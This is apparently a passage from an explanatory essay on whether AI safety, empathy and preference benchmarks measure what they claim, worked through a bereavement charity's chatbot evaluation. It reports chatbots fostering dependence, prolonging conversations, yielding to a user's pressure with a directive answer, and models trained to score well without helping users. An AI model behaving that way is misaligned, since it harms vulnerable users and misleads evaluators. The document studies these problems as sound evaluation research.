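where $d_j$ is higher for easier questions. Imagine a question about social bias with a discrimination of 0.3 for safety, 1.5 for reasoning, and $d_j=0$. A model with a safety of 2 and a reasoning ability of −1 has a 29% chance of passing. A model with a safety of −1 and a reasoning ability of 1 has a 77% chance. On a test made of such questions, the less safe model would get the better score.

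### What safety and bias tests measure

*BenchMIRT*, released by the research institute Ai2 in September 2026, uses the multidimensional form to look for such cases. The researchers analysed the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six about reasoning and ten about safety. They didn't specify which benchmark was meant to measure which ability. The same two main dimensions appeared each time they repeated the analysis, and the researchers identified them as safety and general reasoning.

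| Questions | What they are meant to test | What the results mostly followed |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on social stereotypes | Reasoning |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent | Reasoning, in reverse |
| HarmBench, standard and contextual | Compliance with harmful requests | Safety |
| HarmBench, copyright | Compliance with requests such as for song lyrics | Safety much less than the other HarmBench questions |
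| WildJailbreak, harmful | Resistance to attempts to get around safeguards | Safety |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | Refusing too often | Reasoning |

A leaderboard that averaged BBQ and WMDP scores as "safety" would reward good reasoning on BBQ and penalise it on WMDP. One BBQ question, about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, tests for age bias, but a model also has to keep track of who did what, so a low score may come from poor comprehension. On WMDP, a model gets credit if it refuses to provide dangerous knowledge or doesn't have it, so a model that knows little looks safe.

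Ai2 doesn't conclude that these benchmarks are necessarily flawed. A fair question about bias may well need some reasoning. The problem is reading the score as a measure of safety alone.

Even tests of safe behaviour may not belong on a single scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate ability for each of eight safety benchmarks and analysed how these abilities varied across 134 models. A single factor fitted poorly and explained 47% of the variation, while three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous (the correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77). A developer who made a model refuse more could therefore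 raise its scores on some tests and lower its score on another, leaving its average much the same. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also treats safety benchmarks as covering different kinds of harm rather than measuring a single competence.

### A common factor does not name itself

Researchers choose the names for the factors after the statistics have grouped the scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called one factor truthfulness, although one of the two benchmarks that defined it, Do-Not-Answer, tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The two that defined their contextual harm factor, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, were also the only two of the eight that scored replies by searching for particular strings of text. That factor may partly reflect the scoring method, and the correlations alone can't rule this out.

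A language model's size can also be mistaken for an ability. Larger models do better on most tests, and computer scientists describe this relation with scaling laws. Psychologists' factor models leave size out because people have no equivalent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) compared both approaches with a statistical model that combines them. In the combined model, size influences several abilities, and these influence the scores, with an allowance for measurement error. The paper used results from 4,395 language models on 19 tasks, such as following a chain of logic or detecting sarcasm.

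An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size predicted 47% of the variation in this factor, which is a reason not to interpret it as general intelligence. In the combined model, the three largest factors had more even shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for model size.

The results only partly support this. The combined model also used a different scale for the scores, which stretched the differences near the top and bottom. When Kearns changed the scale but left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale was enough to break up the dominant factor. Adding size did improve the fit relative to the model's complexity.

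Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict the best scores on a task left out of the analysis. The combined model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on scaling laws. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

These methods are better at showing that a benchmark does not measure empathy than at showing that it does. If scores on three empathy tests were unrelated, or tracked reasoning ability, designers would have good reason to doubt that the tests measured empathy. But if the three agreed, the cause might be a judge model that gave longer replies higher scores. To find out, researchers would have to lengthen some replies without improving them and check whether the scores rose. Kearns makes no causal claim, because the thesis only analyses existing scores.

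The factors also depend on which tests go into the analysis. Ai2 found one safety dimension among tests of safety and reasoning, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors among safety tests alone. Neither analysis included a test of emotional support, so neither could have revealed a separate dimension for it.

### Leaderboards built on votes

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models without an answer key. Users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one or call a tie. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same method that scored the replies about moral scenarios. On the scale that Arena displays, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

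$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

where $R$ is a model's rating. The ratings are the values that make the recorded votes most probable. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the time.

Small leads are common at the top. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 50 points separated first place from fiftieth in early May 2026. Under the rating formula, the top model would lose about four in ten decisive votes against the model in fiftieth place. The paper converts the gap to a 53% chance of winning, which doesn't match the formula.

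The formula also assumes that one rating per model is enough to predict every contest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. This may be because voters comparing very similar models concentrate on the few details that differ. Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, so the problem matters more to a developer estimating how often a new version will beat the old one than to someone reading the ranks.

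### Whose preferences enter

Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers, so a rating measures the preferences of the people who chose to take part, on the questions they chose to ask. The French government's equivalent, *compar:IA* (2026), acknowledges this and describes its rankings as indicative, not definitive.

Moondra and colleagues analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. They report that 72% of the decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that each was matched by another user's opposite vote on the same two models. This many votes can cancel even when one model is clearly preferred. If a model wins by 64 votes to 36, the 36 losing votes cancel 36 of the winning ones, so 72% of the votes cancel.

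Differences between languages are stronger evidence against a single ranking. Grok-4 was among the top five of 52 models overall but came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some language groups had few votes, so their rankings can be unreliable. But in data from the same platform, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found pairs of models whose order reversed from one language to another.

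For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow deliberately recruited voters instead. Their 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States each talked to two models at once for at least three turns. They sampled by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match the census. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

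Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Most conversations were requests for information, which rarely give a model a chance to behave unsafely. A clear overall preference may therefore be very weak evidence of safety. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) similarly argues that votes reward answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce accuracy or honesty. When users seek emotional support, voting would favour a warm reply that takes their side in a quarrel.

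### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of a ranking. They used a fast approximation to find influential votes, then removed them and recalculated the ratings exactly.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
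| American professional basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by language models | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. A separate search found three votes whose removal swapped the fifth- and sixth-placed models, changing the top five.

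These are the most damaging votes the search could find, so losing two at random would almost never matter. The votes also date from when GPT-4 led the rankings. The basketball result suggests that the cause is partly close competition rather than unusual carelessness among chatbot users. The result is better read as a practical tie between the two versions of GPT-4, which the leaderboard displayed as first and second place. Error bars don't fully solve this problem, because even when Huang and colleagues ranked models by confidence intervals, a sole leader could lose its position after a few votes were removed.

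MT-bench was much more stable. Its designers wrote 80 questions to separate models by ability, and experts judged the answers. It also compared only six models, so the top scores may have been further apart. Carefully written questions and expert judges probably help, but we can't tell how much from this comparison.

### Why people use leaderboards anyway

Testing models is expensive, and few organisations that need a chatbot can run their own study. A public leaderboard spreads the cost and lets people compare models on the same test. The Open LLM Leaderboard, the source of Kearns's data, evaluated 4,576 models with the same public set of programs and didn't let developers withdraw bad results. Developers' own announcements rarely offer these safeguards. Repeated results on the same test also show progress, until models become too capable for it. The Open LLM Leaderboard closed in March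 2025, and its creators said its tests no longer captured what newer models could do. Voting sites are also cheap to run, because volunteers supply both the questions and the judgements.

There is little evidence about how researchers use these rankings. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students. Seven chose models mainly on the recommendation of colleagues, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. The paper's main conclusion is that all eight distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. By its own count, however, only three described a leaderboard as a way to narrow their options, one of them calling it "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

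All three researchers who worked on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the leading models, which left them less free to ignore the rankings. Those in other fields felt no such pressure. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate how a ranking can shape research even when researchers doubt its value.

Seven participants wanted to see what each model costs, five wanted scores for separate tasks, and four wanted to know who the voters were. Participants also asked for confidence intervals to tell real differences from noise.

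### Profiles, intervals and ties

A defensible leaderboard would show each quality separately before it showed a total. Suppose the charity also tests a third chatbot, model C, and reports 95% confidence intervals:

| | Warmth | Fit | Overall position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8.0 (7.7 to 8.3) | 4.0 (3.5 to 4.5) | Depends on the weights |
| Model B | 6.0 (5.7 to 6.3) | 5.5 (5.0 to 6.0) | Tied with C |
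| Model C | 5.8 (5.5 to 6.1) | 5.3 (4.8 to 5.8) | Tied with B |

B scores slightly higher than C on both qualities, so it would rank higher whatever the weights, but both gaps are well within the margin of error. The leaderboard should show B and C as tied. A is clearly the warmest and clearly the worst at meeting callers' needs, so its position depends on how much the charity decides each quality matters, which more data would not settle. A website could let readers set the weights themselves and watch the order change, or require a minimum score for fit before a model enters the ranking.

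Overlapping intervals are only a rough test for a tie. If every model answered the same messages, a difficult message would lower all their scores together, and the difference between two models could be more certain than either score. Ties in the display should therefore be based on an interval for the difference. A tie doesn't prove that two models are equally good, since a small test will produce ties between models that a larger test could separate.

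Petrova and colleagues come close to this kind of display. They give intervals, separate rankings for each quality and group of voters, and the probability that the leading model is really the best. That probability was 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but many lower-ranked models were impossible to separate. The figure applies to the 28 models they tested and to the preferences of adults in two countries. A charity choosing a chatbot for grieving callers would still need to know whether those preferences match its callers' needs.

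## What a psychologically grounded evaluation requires

The bereavement charity can't use a leaderboard built on other people's preferences to find out which chatbot suits its callers, so suppose it commissions its own evaluation of five candidates. Before each step, it writes down a result that would make it stop. Otherwise, a team that has already spent most of its budget will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

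### Defining what to measure

The charity starts by stating what it will use the score for, which is to choose one chatbot for bereaved adults who write to its night-time service. The score therefore doesn't need to cover children or therapy. People at risk of suicide need a human, so whether the chatbot hands them over is a separate pass-or-fail test, and a good score for support can't make up for failing it.

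The charity's construct is responsive support, which it defines as how well a chatbot's replies fit what a particular caller needs over a whole conversation, including whether the chatbot asks when the need is unclear. Warmth, length and agreement with the caller don't count in themselves. The construct concerns the quality of the replies, and their effect on callers is the criterion that the score should predict.

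The charity can check this definition before it writes any test items. It shows bereaved people and counsellors 40 pairs of replies and asks which reply in each pair is more responsive. If their agreement is still little better than chance after the charity has rewritten the definition once, the project stops because there is no shared construct to measure.

Economides and colleagues offer a broader construct, psychological competence. They define it as an AI system's capacity to support people's thinking, emotional interpretation and decisions in ways that suit the user, the context and the purpose. It has five domains:

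- Context sensitivity: recognising the user's state and situation, including whether the problem has a right answer.
- Emotional responsiveness: matching tone and wording to the user's feelings.
- Social cognition: managing the conversational signals that make a system seem trustworthy or authoritative.
- Behavioural influence: guiding decisions openly, without weakening the user's own judgement.
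- Developmental sensitivity: allowing for differences in vulnerability, for example in children and older adults.

They argue that the unit of evaluation is the interaction between a person and an AI system, not the model alone. In their example, a user in a dispute assumes that the other person meant harm. One system accepts this assumption and recommends a confrontation, while a second acknowledges the user's feelings, keeps other explanations open and leaves the decision to the user.

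If the interaction is the unit of evaluation, a chatbot's competence can differ between callers. It may help a caller who wants to be heard but not one who needs advice. The charity still has to choose one chatbot for everybody, so it must average over interactions, and the average will depend on which callers it samples.

The paper proposing psychological competence presents no data, offers no benchmark, and doesn't test whether raters can tell the five domains apart. Its account suggests that the domains will overlap, since a failure of context sensitivity can cause failures in all the others. The definition also combines what a system can do with how it affects the user, and these need different evidence. The domains are still useful as a checklist. The charity can include the first two in responsive support, score influence on decisions separately, and avoid claims about children.

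### Sampling callers, conversations and raters

The test conversations should vary as the charity's real ones do. Callers differ in whom they have lost and how long ago. Some want to be heard, some want advice, and some don't know what they want. Some talk freely, while others give one-word answers or reject every suggestion. The charity can sample common situations in proportion to how often they occur, then add rare but serious ones. It should report the results for these separately, so that good results in the common situations don't hide poor results in the rare ones.

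Conversation length matters too, because a chatbot can start well and fail later. In one test conversation from the ImpactBench benchmark, a user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help choosing between two jobs. The model offered a balanced way to compare them, but when the user demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." The charity therefore needs to test single exchanges, conversations of six and 20 turns, and some callers who come back on later nights.

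Callers should rate whether the replies met their needs, and counsellors should rate faults that callers may miss, such as reinforcing a grievance. If the two groups rank the chatbots in opposite orders, the charity should publish a separate score for each group instead of a single score.

Poor recruitment can also end the project or shrink it. If hardly any recently bereaved callers agree to take part, the charity can't claim that its results apply to them.

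### What simulated users can establish

Developers often replace callers with language models that play them. This costs little, lets developers test every chatbot with a similar caller, and avoids exposing a grieving person to a chatbot that may be unsafe.

A simulated conversation can show that a chatbot is capable of a harmful response, such as encouraging a caller to keep secrets from their family. The charity could reject the chatbot on that evidence. But simulations can't show whether real callers feel less alone the next day, and a failure rate among simulated callers applies to real callers only if both groups behave alike.

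Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested this resemblance in customer service. They had 451 people carry out 165 tasks, such as booking a flight, with the same AI agent that simulated users normally test. They compared how the people and 31 simulators communicated, reacted to errors and rated the agent. On an index where 100 is a perfect match, different groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave all their information at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, which made the tasks easier.

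*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that testing with simulated users understated agents' performance on the hardest tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones, so the charity couldn't correct the error by subtracting a few points from every score.

In emotional support, the choice of user simulator can change how chatbots rank. Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, trained a simulator on 8,868 Reddit conversations to control features such as how much it disclosed and how strongly it resisted advice. They used it and several existing simulators to test seven supporter models. With cooperative simulated users, the supporters all scored well and differed little. With users from the new simulator, their scores for supportive skills fell sharply and the ranking changed. The supporters kept apologising to users who resisted advice and asking questions of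 users who said little.

Human ratings showed that the judge model's lower marks for conversations with difficult users weren't an artefact of automatic scoring. Two graduate students in clinical psychology rated 60 of the dialogues on a five-point scale. Their ratings were 1.58 points lower for suggestions and 1.92 points lower for informativeness with the new simulator than with a cooperative one. The judge model's marks fell by less than these human ratings did.

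The new simulator is still not a substitute for callers. It followed its assigned profiles only moderately well, with an average F1 of 0.55 out of 1, and people who post on Reddit may not resemble people who contact a bereavement charity. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes common ways of validating simulated people, such as checking that their results go in the same direction as human results or asking raters whether they look real. A simulator could pass either test without showing the differences between chatbots that matter to the charity.

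A better method would be to train the simulator on some real conversations and test it on others. *ChatBench* (2025) did this with conversations in which people used a language model to answer questions. Training raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by more than 20 points on questions the simulator hadn't seen. The charity could collect conversations with two chatbots, tune its simulator on them, and check whether the simulator predicts callers' ratings of a third. If the simulator ranks the chatbots in the wrong order, the charity should use simulated callers only to look for failures.

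### ImpactBench

ImpactBench, the largest recent attempt to evaluate AI's effects on people, relies on simulated users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues released it in October 2026 with the paper *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. It combines 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, on subjects from emotional dependence to legal advice. A model passes the 460 positive metrics by doing something desirable and the 349 negative ones by avoiding something undesirable.

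A language model wrote three situations for each of the 809 metrics, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns and pressed the tested model towards a failure. Testing ten models on all six versions per metric produced 48,540 conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour in question had occurred.

On average, the models passed 68.7% of the positive tests and 53.1% of the negative ones. They were good at encouraging healthy ways of coping, but avoided trying to prolong the conversation only 1.7% of the time. This matters for a night-time service because a caller might be better off going to sleep.

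Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of 162 conversations covering 18 metrics. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. It is unclear from the paper whether this covers all 162 conversations or only the 36 that more than one expert rated. If it was only the 36, the judge matched the experts on 30 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 92%. Either way, the sample is too small to validate 809 metrics.

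The experts also had doubts about the tests themselves. They judged the example conversations adequate in 20 of 33 assessments, and some questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. On the four metrics that several experts rated, agreement between them (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.12 to 0.54. It was lowest on whether a model supports a learner step by step, so a judge has little expert agreement to match on that metric.

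The models' rankings depended partly on how the results were weighted. The table shows the share of negative tests that the top four models passed, first with every conversation weighted equally and then with every benchmark weighted equally.

| Model | Equal conversations | Equal benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
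| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

Two benchmarks supply 183 of the 349 negative metrics, so they make up 52% of the first column but only 8% of the second. The order on positive tests was the same under both methods.

Rankings also shifted between teenage and adult users, according to the abstract, though each model's strengths and weaknesses stayed broadly similar. Some behaviours changed more. For example, models gave emotional support without encouraging dependence 20 percentage points less often to teenagers than to adults. For a single metric, that is a difference of six conversations out of 30. The paper also picked out this result as the largest fall of its kind, so it is more a reason for further testing than a firm finding.

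Luna was both the judge and one of the models tested. When every conversation counted equally, Luna and Terra, a model from the same family, ranked in the top two. That may reflect their quality, but a judge biased towards its own model family would produce the same result. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had Luna judge 240 conversations three times, which measures only its consistency.

For the charity, the overall ranking matters less than the emotional dependence benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 led that benchmark's negative tests with 43 passes out of 72, about five more than Terra. That lead is too small to decide a contract, but it shows why the charity should read the separate results.

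MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that the scores come from stress tests and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. They also don't measure effects on users, so a model can pass a test of supporting independence without making anyone more independent.

### Running the pilot and testing the score

The charity's pilot might use all five chatbots, 20 situations and four raters. The charity can then use the differences in scores between chatbots, situations and raters to estimate how many situations and raters the full study needs to reach a reliability of, say, 0.80. If it can't afford that many ratings, it stops. If reliability is low because the chatbots are about equally good, it can also stop and choose the cheapest.

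A reliable score might still measure something other than responsive support, so the charity needs to test what raises and lowers it. With only five chatbots, correlations between their average scores are of little use, because even a correlation of 0.87 could be due to chance. Experiments on individual replies are more informative:

1. Move a good reply into another caller's conversation. Its score should fall.
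2. Add sentences that repeat what the reply has already said. Its score shouldn't rise.
3. Make the reply agree with an unfair accusation against a relative. Its score shouldn't rise, even if callers find the new version warmer.

If the first change makes no difference, the score doesn't measure fit and the project stops. If either of the other two changes raises the score, the charity can rewrite the scoring instructions once and repeat the test with new replies.

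The charity should also compare different ways of measuring the same quality. Suppose a judge model's marks for responsiveness correlate 0.35 with counsellors' marks for responsiveness, but 0.80 with the model's own marks for warmth. The model's marks then barely distinguish responsiveness from warmth, so the charity shouldn't use it to score responsiveness.

Some existing tests can help evaluators measure related qualities separately. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, has 19 metrics, including separate ones for detecting a crisis, deferring harmfully to the user and fostering dependence. If the chatbots that score highest for responsive support are also the most deferential, the charity should check whether its raters are rewarding flattery.

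### Checking scores against what happens to callers

Finally, the charity has to find out whether a higher score means better results for callers. It could write two sets of instructions for one chatbot, so that one version scores clearly higher for responsive support. It would then randomly assign consenting callers to a version and ask them the next day whether they felt less alone than before they wrote.

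Suppose 50% of callers say yes with the lower-scoring version, and the charity wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The number of callers needed for each version is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times(0.25+0.24)}{0.01}\approx 385$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares. If a fifth of callers don't reply the next day, the charity has to recruit about 480 for each version, or 960 in all.

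After four weeks, evaluators should ask callers how often they have talked to friends and family, because a chatbot could comfort people each night while replacing the company they need. If the higher-scoring version brings no worthwhile improvement, or leaves callers more isolated, the charity shouldn't use the score to choose a chatbot. If serious distress rises, the trial should end at once.

This trial would show that one way of raising the score helps callers, but not that the benchmark ranks different chatbots correctly. Testing the ranking requires outcomes for many chatbots. With 20 chatbots, a correlation between scores and outcomes has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. At 100 callers per chatbot, the study would need 2,000 callers, and each chatbot's result would still be uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

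A search for trials and longitudinal studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that related scores on an empathy or emotional-support benchmark to measured outcomes in real users. Several studies include part of the design needed to do this.

*ChatBench* comes closest in form, although it measures accuracy, not well-being. It used 7,336 conversations to compare how well two language models answered 396 questions alone with how well people answered them with the models' help. It found that a model's accuracy when answering alone didn't predict the accuracy of people using it, and that the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. If a benchmark can miss how well users do even when the questions have an answer key, an empathy benchmark needs at least as much checking.

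In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people spent six weeks using three versions of an exercise coach that differed in how empathetically they replied. The participants struggled to tell the versions apart, and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful. Yet their average daily steps rose more with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow advice rose faster. Thirteen people are too few to establish the effect, but the study shows how a benchmark built on users' ratings could favour the version that helps them less.

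Other trials test whether a whole product works. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), one group had a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a breakup, while a control group only answered survey questions. The chatbot reduced distress, and the effect was still present a week later. Chatbot users also rated their session as more empathetic and supportive than the control group rated theirs (6.26 versus 4.78). But because the trial tested only one chatbot, it cannot show whether a more empathetic one would have helped more, or whether the benefit came from the exercise itself. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomized trial of a well-being app for American college students, also tests the app as a whole.

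*Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Sustained use predicted lower well-being, and less contact with other people accounted for the relation. People who were already withdrawing from others may have turned to the chatbots, so this doesn't prove harm. Still, this finding and the 28-day experiment in which personal conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences away from human company are both good reasons to include human contact among the outcomes.

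### Cost, speed, privacy and comparability

Following people over time takes money and expertise that many teams lack, as the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, points out. The charity can limit the cost by using simulated callers and a judge model to eliminate chatbots with obvious faults, then spending most of its budget on those that remain. It can also run the trial within its normal service, where the only extra contact with most callers is a short message the next day. The trial is still expensive for a small charity, but several charities could share one, since they all need to know whether the score predicts anything.

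Developers may release new models before a trial finishes. If 20 callers a night agree to take part, recruiting 960 takes 48 nights, and the four-week follow-up brings the total to about 11 weeks. The charity can ask its supplier to keep the tested version available for that time. The evidence about the score may also still apply after the model is replaced, because the trial tests whether more responsive replies help callers.

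That evidence holds only for a limited time, however, because a developer might train a new model to earn high scores without helping callers. *Position*, a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, recommends rerunning the same scenarios after every update. The charity should also have people rate a fresh sample of conversations each time, and repeat the outcome trial if these ratings no longer match the automatic scores.

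Privacy is a harder problem, because a conversation about a death can identify a family even without names. Callers should be able to use the service without joining the study, and to answer the next-day question without letting anyone read their conversation. Counsellors would rate only the conversations that callers had agreed to share. People who share may differ from those who don't, so the charity should compare the two groups' next-day answers. If the answers differ greatly, the counsellors' ratings don't represent the service as a whole.

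An evaluation designed for one charity is hard to compare with anyone else's. Organisations can partly solve this by sharing a core set of situations and scoring instructions and adding their own local ones. ImpactBench helps by giving every metric the same form, and by fixing what the simulated user tries to do at certain turns. In a test of repeated conversations, this reduced disagreement about whether they had covered the planned objectives from 18.9% to 6.1%. Some of the shared situations should stay private so that developers can't train on them. A common ranking would be easy to read, but it could be wrong for two services whose callers differ.

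The charity also has to test the product that callers will use. Researchers usually send messages directly to a model, but companies add their own instructions, memory and safeguards, and some companion services don't give researchers direct access.

### What a small team can do

A team of two or three people with a few thousand pounds can't run the outcome trial, but it can still define its construct, state the intended use, experiment on replies and publish its errors. MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* documents an open set of programs that the team could use to generate scenarios, simulate conversations and score them.

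| What the team does | What it can claim | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 50 written messages with swapped and lengthened replies | The score responds to fit and not to length in these messages | Claims about long conversations |
| Runs simulated conversations and has people check 100 of the judge's marks | One chatbot fails more often than another under this test | How often either fails with real callers |
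| Asks 30 volunteers to try two chatbots | What users notice, and any large difference in preference | Small differences, and the views of groups it didn't recruit |
| Has no follow-up | The quality of the replies | Any claim that the chatbot helps people |

With 30 volunteers, at least 21 have to prefer the same chatbot before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The team should therefore report a result of 18 to 12 as a tie for practical purposes.

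The team should also give the score a modest name. Readers who see "Empathy score" may assume everything in the right-hand column. "Fit of replies to 50 bereavement messages, rated by four counsellors" is less attractive in a product announcement, but readers can tell from it what the number means and what further evidence the charity would need before relying on it.
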